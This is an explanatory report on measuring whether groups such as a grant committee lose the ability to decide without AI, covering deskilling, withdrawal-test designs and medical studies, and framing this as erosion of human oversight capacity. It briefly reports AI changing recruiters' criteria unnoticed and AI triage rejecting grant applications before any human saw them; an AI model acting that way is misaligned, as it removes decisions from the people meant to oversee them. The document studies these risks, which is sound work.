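# Measuring whether relying on AI weakens groups' ability to decide things without it

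## What groups hand over to AI and what they could lose

Group decision-making is how several people, who know different things and often want different things, settle on one course of action. Hiring panels, hospital boards and parliaments all do it. Much of the work comes before any vote, when somebody has to decide what the meeting is about, think of the possible choices and read the evidence. In some organisations, AI systems built on large language models (programs that can read, summarise and write text) now do part of that preparation.

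A group that lets AI prepare its decisions may get better results day to day but become worse at deciding when the AI is unavailable, or when it is wrong and nobody has noticed. Losing an ability through lack of use is usually called deskilling. Whether this happens to groups, and how badly, has to be tested, and so far researchers have mostly studied individuals.

### A grant committee and its three tasks

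Research funders are already experimenting with AI in their decisions. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, wants to cut the time it takes to process grants by at least half by 2031. It plans to test AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made, and it promises to keep human judgement central. It has also put about £200,000 into a university project that tries AI in four roles, including separating out weak proposals and combining reviewers' opinions, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*.

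In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that in one call for proposals, AI had removed half of the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any person saw them. After a backlash, CRANE, the organisation behind the call, promised to reassess all the removed applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

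A hypothetical committee of seven people awards research grants. Each round it receives forty applications and can fund eight. The members did all the work themselves for years, then gave three tasks to an AI system.

The AI drafts the committee's agenda, which sets out which applications the members will discuss, in what order and for how long. An application listed near the bottom, under "no discussion needed", has little chance of success. When the members drew up the agenda themselves, they had to argue about which applications deserved their time, and to do that they needed an overview of all of them.

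The AI also lists the options. It might propose funding the best eight in full, funding twelve on smaller budgets, or holding two back for revision. Choosing from a list is easier than writing one, but a member who only chooses gets no practice asking what the list is missing.

The AI also summarises each application in a page and adds a paragraph on how they compare. The Innovation and Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), written for UK funders, rates language models as reliable at condensing a long document but much less reliable at evidence synthesis, which means working out what several sources show together. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap. But even a summary without errors would change the committee, because seven people who would have noticed different things in the full application would all miss whatever the summary left out.

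The members still formally decide by voting, but they may hand over more to the AI than they meant to. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, describes AI systems altering the criteria for judging applicants in ways that one recruiter "didn't notice". Our committee could lose control of its own standards in the same way if the AI's ranking gave more weight to, say, an applicant's publication record without the members noticing.

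### Why a group's ability is more than its members' skills

Suppose one application proposes a medical trial in twenty rural clinics. One committee member knows that half of them have closed. Another knows that the statistical design fails with fewer than fifteen clinics. Neither fact alone rules out the proposal, so the committee will see the problem only if both members share what they know. A group has to pool facts like these together, because no member can do it for the others.

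It depends on other shared habits. Somebody has to know whom to ask about rural clinics. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory" for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. A junior member has to be able to tell the chair that she is wrong. Eventually the seven must stop arguing and settle on eight names they can all defend. People build these habits by deciding things together, and a committee that receives a finished comparison has fewer chances to use them.

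Panel members can start surprisingly far apart. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared human and AI scores for 2,267 British grant applications. The rank correlation between two panel members' scores averaged only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Some of that gap is surely noise, but some presumably reflects different knowledge and priorities, which discussion could bring out. The best of the six AI models did worse, with a correlation of 0.14 with individual panel members. The models were small, freely downloadable ones well behind the strongest available, so this result is weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026.

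Psychologists have tried to measure a group's general ability directly. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. This "collective intelligence" correlated only weakly with the members' IQ. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,356 groups and found that the way members worked together predicted collective intelligence better than their individual skill did. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) divides this ability into collective memory,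 attention and reasoning.

Rowe and colleagues dispute this because the 2021 analysis drew only on studies that used one research team's own tests, and left out other published work, most of which reached different conclusions. In their experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one, and individual and collective scores both predicted marks on group assignments moderately well. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

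Twenty-nine groups are too few to settle the dispute, but it affects how to measure deskilling. Testing the seven committee members one by one would reveal most of any loss if Bates and Gupta are right, but could miss most of it if Riedl and colleagues are right.

### Losing a skill, never having it, and not trying

A committee that does badly without its AI has not necessarily lost a skill. Doctors have distinguished the possibilities most carefully, and *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) describes three. Deskilling means losing a skill one once had. "Never-skilling" means failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work from which a beginner would have learned it. "Mis-skilling" means learning a wrong skill by absorbing the AI's errors or biases as if they were good practice.

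All three could occur in the same group. A member with ten years' service used to compare forty applications in a weekend and now finds that she can't, which is deskilling. A colleague who joined last year has never compared applications without the AI. A third member has picked up the idea from the AI's summaries that a long publication list is the best sign of a good project, and he will go on believing it after somebody switches the system off.

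The second case has some experimental support, among individuals. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers an unfamiliar coding exercise, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The trial used one short exercise, so it shows people learning less from a task but didn't test whether they lost older skills.

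Telling deskilling from never-skilling takes more than one test, because someone who has lost a skill and someone who never learned it may both fail. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, suggests looking at how fast people improve once they practise again. Memory research has found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, even when they cannot recall any of it. On that basis he predicts that people who have lost a skill will improve quickly and those who never learned it will not. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on doctors who work with AI or on committees.

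A group can lose an ability when members leave, even if no individual has forgotten anything. If three experienced people retire from a committee and their successors have only ever worked with the AI, the committee has lost the ability to do that work without it. This is deskilling of the group, though it results from never-skilling among the successors, who never learned to do the work themselves.

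A group may also do worse without the AI because its members make less effort. On a day without it, they may skim the applications because they expect it back next month, and score badly even though their skills are intact. Low effort could also explain the best-known medical finding, a drop in how often Polish doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors who ran that study suggested that colleagues used to AI might become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. A reminder or higher stakes might restore effort within a day, whereas recovering a lost skill takes practice.

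Two other terms describe what people do while the AI is still running. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, as when a committee member stops opening the original applications after a year of accurate summaries. Automation bias means relying on the system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. For example, a member might see no warning and conclude that the budget is sound without checking the budget table in front of her.

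Even fully skilled people can show complacency or automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Committee members normally work under those conditions. The review also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Both problems are distinct from deskilling but can lead to it, because people who don't check get no practice at judging.

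### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about automation and skill, mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

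Operators who only monitor an automated system do not practise the skills they need to take over from it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching cannot fully replace practice, because operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

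They also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary running required, but they have had less practice.

Even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Engineers also often install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

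Her last two points concern the longer run. The first supervisors of an automated plant used to run it by hand, and they rely on skills that their successors will never acquire. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators so seldom get to practise. She suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers laugh at that, regular time on a simulator.

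The fading of unused knowledge, the problem of successors and the missing picture of the current state all carry over to a grant committee. Members who have read only summaries don't know the applications themselves, so if the AI fails on the morning of the meeting, they have to start from scratch. The time pressure mostly does not carry over, because a committee, unlike a crew in flight, can usually postpone its meeting by a week and read the applications.

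The committee's members may not recognise when they ought to take over, because a bad set of grants looks much like a good one, perhaps for years. Plant operators have clearer signs, since a failing plant sets off alarms or visibly swings out of control. Bainbridge was also reasoning about single operators, from engineering practice and laboratory studies. The mechanism she describes could work on groups, but she did not measure whether it does.

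### Human oversight, and the missing evidence on groups

The argument matters for AI safety because many plans for controlling AI systems end with a person or panel who can step in. Oversight capacity is people's ability to judge, correct, override or replace an AI system's decisions, and laws and company policies that require human oversight are written on the assumption that people have it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It argues that people stay accountable for the outcome but lose the hands-on experience they would need to fix a serious failure. One remedy it proposes is to deliberately give some tasks to people so that they keep their skills, even though this is slightly less efficient.

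AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found no work on it. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and much of the relevant research appears in medical and psychological journals. But those studies usually cover one person using one tool. Greengrass, for instance, largely leaves team reasoning out of his framework.

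Results about individuals could overstate or understate how much ability a group has lost. Suppose four of the seven members can no longer compare applications well. If the other three still can, and everyone knows who they are, the committee may decide as well as before. Now suppose all seven still read applications as well as before when tested alone, but they have not argued over one together in two years. The member who knows about the closed clinics no longer thinks to mention them, and the other members don't think to ask.

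## Defining the ability and putting the loss into numbers

Finding out whether the grant committee has become worse at choosing requires scoring its choices with and without the AI on the same scale. Suppose an expert panel has spent months ranking a set of past applications, and a committee scores up to 100 points for how closely its choices match the panel's ranking. The experts may be wrong about some applications, but the scale is good enough to illustrate the calculation.

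The figures in this example are hypothetical. The committee scored 62 before it had AI. After a year of using AI, it scored 78 with the system on, then 57 on a similar set of applications with the system off. Comparable committees that never used AI went from 62 to 64 over the same year.

### Withdrawal drop, net loss and recovery time

Aided performance (A) is a group's average score with the AI available, and unaided performance (U) is its average score without it. Both change over time, so each needs a date. U₀ is the unaided score before the group had the AI. N is the unaided score the group would have today if it had never used AI. Nobody can observe N directly, so the scores of committees that never had AI serve as an estimate.

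| Quantity | Formula | Grant committee |
|---|---|---|
| Aided performance | A = average score with the AI | 78 |
| Unaided performance | U = average score without the AI | 57 |
| Withdrawal drop | A − U | 78 − 57 = 21 |
| Net loss | N − U | 64 − 57 = 7 |
| Recovery time | time from withdrawal until U is back at U₀ | three rounds, if the next scores are 59, 61 and 62 |

If the AI fails tomorrow, the committee can expect to do 21 points worse than it does today. Most of that is not lost ability, because the withdrawal drop has two parts:

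A − U = (A − N) + (N − U)

21 = 14 + 7

The 14 points are the AI's benefit over never having had it. They disappear when the system is switched off, just as anyone does sums more slowly without a calculator. Only the other 7 points are a net loss.

Neither the withdrawal drop nor the net loss can be inferred from the other. If the committee had scored 64 with the AI off, its withdrawal drop would have been 14 points and its net loss zero. If it had scored only 60 with a poor AI and then 57 without it, the drop would have been 3 points and the net loss still 7.

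A simple before-and-after comparison gives a third number, the committee's 5-point fall from 62 to 57. This understates the loss because the other committees improved by 2 points. The same comparison would overstate the loss if this year's applications had been harder and the other committees had slipped 3 points to 59, since the net loss would then be only 2 points.

Recovery also needs to be measured against the other committees. A committee that climbs back to 62 has regained its earlier score, but if the others have reached 65 by then, it is still 3 points behind where it would have been. And if a committee's score normally swings by 8 points between rounds, a single test cannot establish a 7-point loss.

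Net loss has a formal counterpart in statistics. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call it the "skilling effect". Write 1 for each decision somebody makes with the algorithm and 0 for each one without. The skilling effect at a given date is the average of

Y(1, 1, …, 1, 0) − Y(0, 0, …, 0, 0)

where Y is the result of the latest decision. The first term describes people who had the algorithm every time until now, the second people who never had it. A negative value means deskilling, so our committee's skilling effect is −7.

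Their "global effect" compares always having the algorithm with never having it, and for our committee it is +14. They split it into an immediate effect, from first using the algorithm, and a habituation effect, from using it repeatedly. Suppose a committee that had never used AI would score 80 if it received the system today. The immediate effect would then be +16 and the habituation effect −2, so a year's use would have made our committee slightly worse even at working with the AI, possibly because members became complacent.

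Few trials can separate these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. Their framework assumes that one decision-maker's use of the algorithm does not affect another's decisions. Committee members do affect one another, so a trial has to treat each committee as one decision-maker and include many committees.

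### Why reports confuse the figures

"Performance fell by a fifth without AI" could describe a withdrawal drop, a net loss or a before-and-after fall. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models how people come to depend on AI, mixes such measures when it estimates rates of forgetting from several published figures. One is the 17% gap on an unaided exam between students who had practised with GPT-4 and other students, who did better. Another is the 21% fall in Polish doctors' detection of precancerous growths from one period to a later one. A third is the 38% of airline pilots who failed basic awareness tasks after long use of autopilot, which is a failure rate, not a decline. The estimated rates of forgetting differ by a factor of about 25. The paper attributes this to how firmly people learn different skills, but some of the spread may come from treating unlike numbers as the same quantity.

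People can also improve while using AI but still end up less skilled than they would have been without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some of them could ask an AI for help. Between the first and last phases, both without AI, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people who never had AI and by 1.32 for people who had cheap access to it. That shortfall of 0.63 is visible only when the two groups are compared. The difference was statistically weak, and it came from speed, since the groups were equally accurate at the end. A net loss of this kind is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

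Good results with the AI can hide a loss of unaided ability. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the AI phase to predict later unaided scores, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and slightly too low for those who had not.

A withdrawal drop without any net loss is also common. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an OECD review found several studies in which people did better with generative AI but had no advantage (a net loss of zero), and were sometimes worse off, once they lost it. How people use the AI also seems to matter. In the experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received feedback meant to help them decide what to hand over to the AI scored close to a no-AI group on the unaided test. All of these studies tested individuals.

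### Skill, group process and persistence

A net loss of 7 points can occur because members judge applications less well, because the committee combines their judgements less well, or because people give up sooner. These causes have different remedies, so separating them is useful.

A measured loss of ability can partly reflect lower persistence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, who gave people an AI assistant and then took it away without warning. Those people then solved 57% of fraction problems, against 73% for people who never had the assistant, a net loss of 16 percentage points after a short session. But they also gave up on more problems, and they may have known how to solve some of those.

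An evaluator could start by raising the stakes for the grant committee. She tells the members that the next round is real, that the AI is not coming back and that they will have to defend each choice to the applicants. Suppose their score rises from 57 to 59, while the committees that never used AI are told the same and stay at 64. Then lower effort accounted for 2 of the 7 points in the original gap.

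Next, she has every member rank the applications alone, before any discussion, and averages the rankings. That average involves no teamwork, so it reflects the members' own skill. Suppose it scores 55 for our committee and 56 for the others, so lost skill accounts for 1 point. Discussion then raises our committee's score by 4 points, to 59, and the others' by 8, to 64. The remaining 4 points of net loss therefore come from group process.

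| Part of the net loss | How to detect it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | score recovers when the stakes rise | 2 |
| Members' skill | members' separate rankings, averaged, are worse | 1 |
| Group process | discussion adds less than it does elsewhere | 4 |

The split is less clean than the table suggests. People who have stopped trying also argue less, so some of what looks like poor process may be poor effort, and a speech may not undo a year's habit of giving up early. Effort also builds skill over time. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of the AI phase working on their own gained more ability, but the number of times they asked for help did not predict their gains after controlling for effort and initial ability. Weak group process can be tested more directly by giving each member a different piece of the evidence.

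### Measuring a group's general ability

Psychologists have long compared a group's score with its members' scores. Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, distinguish weak synergy, where the group beats its average member, from strong synergy, where it beats its best one:

weak synergy = group score − average member's score

strong synergy = group score − best member's score

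If our seven members score 48 on average when working alone and the best scores 58, the unaided committee's score of 57 is 9 points above its average member's and 1 point below its best member's. The committee would do better to let its best member decide, provided the others could tell who that was.

The standard for a good result depends on the task. Janssens and colleagues cite one experiment in which groups of three or more beat the best of the same number of individuals working alone on problems with a provable answer. They also cite a brainstorming study in which groups produced fewer ideas than the same people would have separately. A committee that lists no more options than its best member may therefore be normal, and only a comparison with similar committees can show a loss.

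The "collective intelligence factor" is a more ambitious measure, based on the logic of IQ tests. It uses factor analysis, a statistical technique, to extract what groups' scores on different tasks have in common. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* reports two experiments. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over scarce resources. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18%.

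Each group then played draughts against a computer. The factor predicted the results better than the members' average IQ did, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.18. A second experiment, with 152 groups, produced a similar factor. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. If AI changes how members talk to one another, a test of this kind might detect the change even if their IQs stay the same.

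Critics doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that it explained little of the variation in scores on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups made little effort and so did badly on every task, which would make the scores look as if they reflected a common ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data do not support the suspicion about effort, but agreed that the measures need improving.

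*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled the research and found that the factor predicted performance on later tasks with a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups. The results varied widely. Woolley's team and its collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had wholly or partly failed. This pattern lends the critics some support but does not prove them right, because about four in five of the studies were too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.26.

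More recent work divides a group's ability into several parts instead of giving it a single number. Kommol and colleagues found that their three-part model of memory, attention and reasoning fitted best in groups that had been together long enough to develop shared habits. A standing grant committee is such a group. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* summarises another analysis, which proposes three different parts: generating ideas, resolving conflict and carrying out tasks.

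To measure deskilling, it makes sense to score the committee on grant decisions and treat a general test battery as an extra, because a committee could lose its ability to compare applications and still solve puzzles as well as ever. If both scores fall, the cause is probably how the members work together or how hard they try.

### When a lost skill matters

Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, argues that most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Telegraph operators' skills disappeared along with the telegraph, and few people miss long division. Teachers worried about calculators, but Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' mathematical skills. They add that generative AI might turn out differently because it can take over the reasoning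 that a calculator leaves to its user.

Even where skill does fall, the tool may more than make up for it. Appiah compares the colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unaided detection rate dropped by six percentage points, with pooled data on 24,000 patients, in which AI raised detection by about 20%. If working with AI saves lives, he thinks doctors would be irresponsible to insist on working alone. The evidence on both sides of his comparison is weaker than these figures suggest. Margondai and colleagues point out that the colonoscopy study covered only nineteen doctors, that its before and after patient groups differed in ways that affect detection, and that a randomised trial of the same class of AI found no benefit.

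The committee's figures strongly support letting the skill go. If the AI is available in a share p of rounds, the committee averages 78p + 57(1 − p). That beats the 64 it would have scored without ever using AI if p is above one third, which is the net loss (7) divided by the withdrawal drop (21). If the AI fails in one round out of twenty, the committee gains 14 points in each of nineteen rounds and loses 7 in the other. The round without AI would have to matter more than 38 times as much as an ordinary one for the committee to be worse off overall.

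Some skills are important enough to keep in reserve. The United States Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars because an enemy might jam GPS. Appiah uses this example to show that only some people in a system need to keep a reserve skill, since a few trained sailors may be enough for a fleet. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that handing over a task is harmless when the delegate is reliable and people seldom need the skill for anything important. A funder with ten panels could follow the navy's example and have one of them work without AI. It would need a whole panel because arguing with other members, unlike using a sextant, is a habit no one can keep up alone.

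The calculation also assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed. If it is running but wrong, the committee may score far below 57, and no one will call on the members who could have stopped it. People also need some skill to get good results from a working AI. Appiah describes an experiment in which people and an AI sorted pictures of similar birds. People had good intuitions about the birds, and together they and the AI did better than either alone. With fake hotel reviews, people's intuitions were poor, and they made the results worse by overruling the AI too often. So a committee that loses its judgement may eventually lose some of its 78 points too.

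Legitimacy is a different kind of reason to preserve the ability, because it would hold even if the AI never failed. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) argues that people should keep the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy, such as making informed choices about one's life, reaching democratic decisions and judging moral questions. The paper also claims that AI cannot simulate these skills. That claim is risky to rely on, given how many abilities AI has acquired, but the argument doesn't need it. A rejected applicant can fairly ask for reasons from somebody who understands them and has the authority to change the decision. A committee that can only repeat the AI's comparison cannot give reasons of its own, even if the comparison is good.

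How much this loss matters depends on the decision. Few people would care whether a committee understands how its software sorts applications by postcode, but it seems much worse for a committee to forget how to decide what a public research fund is for.

### Heavy use and loss of power

Many proposals for tracking AI's effect on human influence only count how much people use AI. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that such counts do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write all their code, for example, they may just be getting more done. Similarly, a committee that runs every application through an AI could have a net loss of 7 points or of zero.

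Rising use of AI does not by itself show that skill has declined, since use of any helpful tool can be expected to rise, and confidence is a poor substitute for a score on an unaided task. Some research, such as *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), nevertheless treats both as evidence that skill has eroded. That paper surveyed people three times and found that the share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. By the last survey, participants were turning to AI for 74.0% of difficult problems and had little confidence in handling the most complex tasks themselves.

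The post suggests combining usage figures with interviews and looking for other signs of lost control. People may become less able to predict what a system will do, report feeling less powerful, or approve whatever the AI decides. An evaluator can check for the last of these by sending them cases they ought to reject. A grant committee could pass this test and still be powerless in practice. One reader replied that oversight can fail because an institution fears liability or acts too slowly, even when its people have correctly spotted the problem.

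## Testing people and groups after the AI is taken away

An evaluator can measure the grant committee's unaided score by switching the AI off. To find the committee's net loss from using AI, she also has to estimate what it would have scored if it had never used AI. Depending on how she makes that estimate, she may find a large loss, a small one or none.

### Four kinds of withdrawal test

Researchers have compared people with their own earlier performance, with other people who never had AI, and with people elsewhere who still have it.

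| Design | Procedure | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Score people without AI, introduce it, then score them without it again | Differences between one person and another | Practice, harder cases, a heavier workload |
| Before, during and after | Add a score with the AI on, and take the last score once the AI has gone | Also the chance that the AI never helped | The same changes over time |
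| Randomised trial with later removal | Draw lots for who gets AI, take it away, then test everybody without it | Practice, harder cases and workload, which affect both arms | Unequal dropout, hidden AI use, how long the effect lasts |
| Outage or ban | Compare people who suddenly lose AI with people who keep it | People choosing for themselves when to stop | How much of the gap is lost ability |

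Only the randomised trial estimates net loss directly, because its control group never gets AI and so shows what would have happened without it. With the other designs, the evaluator has to argue that nothing else changed.

That argument is hard to make when a task is new to people, because they improve quickly with practice. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the 75 people who never asked the AI for help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects a minute to 3.86 within about an hour, a rise of 90%. Those who asked for help finished at 3.42. They had chosen to ask, so the AI may not have caused the difference. But a study of AI users alone could easily have found an improvement and missed any loss.

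### Short trials with individuals

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the three randomised trials mentioned earlier, with 1,222 participants in total. In the original fraction trial, people worked through 12 problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. Both groups then worked on three more problems without AI. The group that had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of these, and the control group solved 74%.

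Some of that 17-point gap may come from the exclusion rule. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone bad at fractions would miss that cutoff when working alone but could meet it by copying from GPT-5. The rule removed 26% of the control arm and only 3% of the AI arm, so the people left in the control arm were probably better at fractions to begin with.

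When the researchers repeated the trial with 667 new people, they gave everyone three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared and used the scores to decide whom to exclude. The two arms then lost similar shares of people, and the gap between them shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%). Both estimates of the gap are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, are roughly 8 to 26 points for the first trial and 1 to 11 points for the second, so chance may explain part of the change.

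The reading trial used practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its analysis included 168 people, far fewer than the headline figure of 1,222. People who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for the control group. The confidence interval for this 13-point gap is roughly 4 to 22 points. AI users also skipped more questions (8%, compared with 1%).

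Comparing people who chose to use the AI with people who chose not to would have produced a far larger gap. In the repeated fraction trial, the 61% of the AI arm who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 12% who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control arm. People who ignore an assistant are probably already good at fractions, and three easy questions at the start would hardly reveal that, so some of the 24-point difference between the two groups reflects skill they had before the trial.

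The AI users had missed some practice and may have got used to quick answers. But people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so this isn't deskilling in the strict sense. Their pay did not depend on being right, so they lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

Missed practice also explains the best-known result from schools, the 17% exam gap mentioned earlier. It comes from a randomised trial in secondary-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite. A version of GPT-4 designed to tutor the students reduced the harm. The students were still learning the material, so the trial is evidence of never-skilling.

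Some benefits can remain after the AI is taken away. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a problem at an imaginary business and write to their boss about it. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. Everybody then answered questions about the same case without AI. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among people with more education, the difference was 0.07, which could be due to chance.

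This result is compatible with the fraction trials because the tests differed. Liu and colleagues set new problems, while Cruces and colleagues asked about a case that people had just worked on, often with the AI's diagnosis in front of them. Remembering a good answer would help, so Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the result learning. They also paid people according to their performance, including on the follow-up questions.

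Time spent on the task also seems to matter. Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, fast and slow workers did about equally well while they had it, but the slower workers scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher after it was taken away. People chose their own pace, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the randomised arms.

A committee could produce either result. If the evaluator tests its members on applications that the AI has already compared for them, the members may do better than a committee that never had AI. To find out whether they can still compare applications themselves, she has to give them new ones.

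### The dispute over colonoscopy

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known withdrawal study of working professionals. It used a before-and-after design at four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was then active only on some dates, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

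The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so never-skilling, or failing to learn the skill in the first place, cannot explain the fall.

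Other changes might explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics filled the free slots from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also changed, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also points out that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients were assigned at random to examinations with or without AI.

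The study's figures for examinations with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using the software and 22.4% when not using it, a difference of only 2.9 points. Even with AI, they did slightly worse than they had before it was introduced. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both of the later rates would be low.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that AI looked helpful in earlier trials partly because exposure to it had made doctors worse when they worked without it. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control arm had used AI before.

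The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result, though the study was too small to exclude chance. This weakens a criticism from Margondai and colleagues, who find the lack of a statistically significant fall hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but these were rare, at about six per hundred examinations.

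Budzyń and colleagues also argue that such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. That is plausible, but their experience also makes it less likely that they lost a skill built up over an average of 28 years. If the AI was responsible at all, a better explanation seems to be that they paid less attention on days without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among seven less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Among six experienced doctors, it was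 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the two periods without AI.

The experienced doctors are the fairer comparison with the doctors in Poland. An odds ratio of 1 means detection did not change, and a lower ratio means doctors found growths less often.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 |
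| Time of the later test | while doctors still used AI on other days | after AI had gone |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Rate afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.12 |

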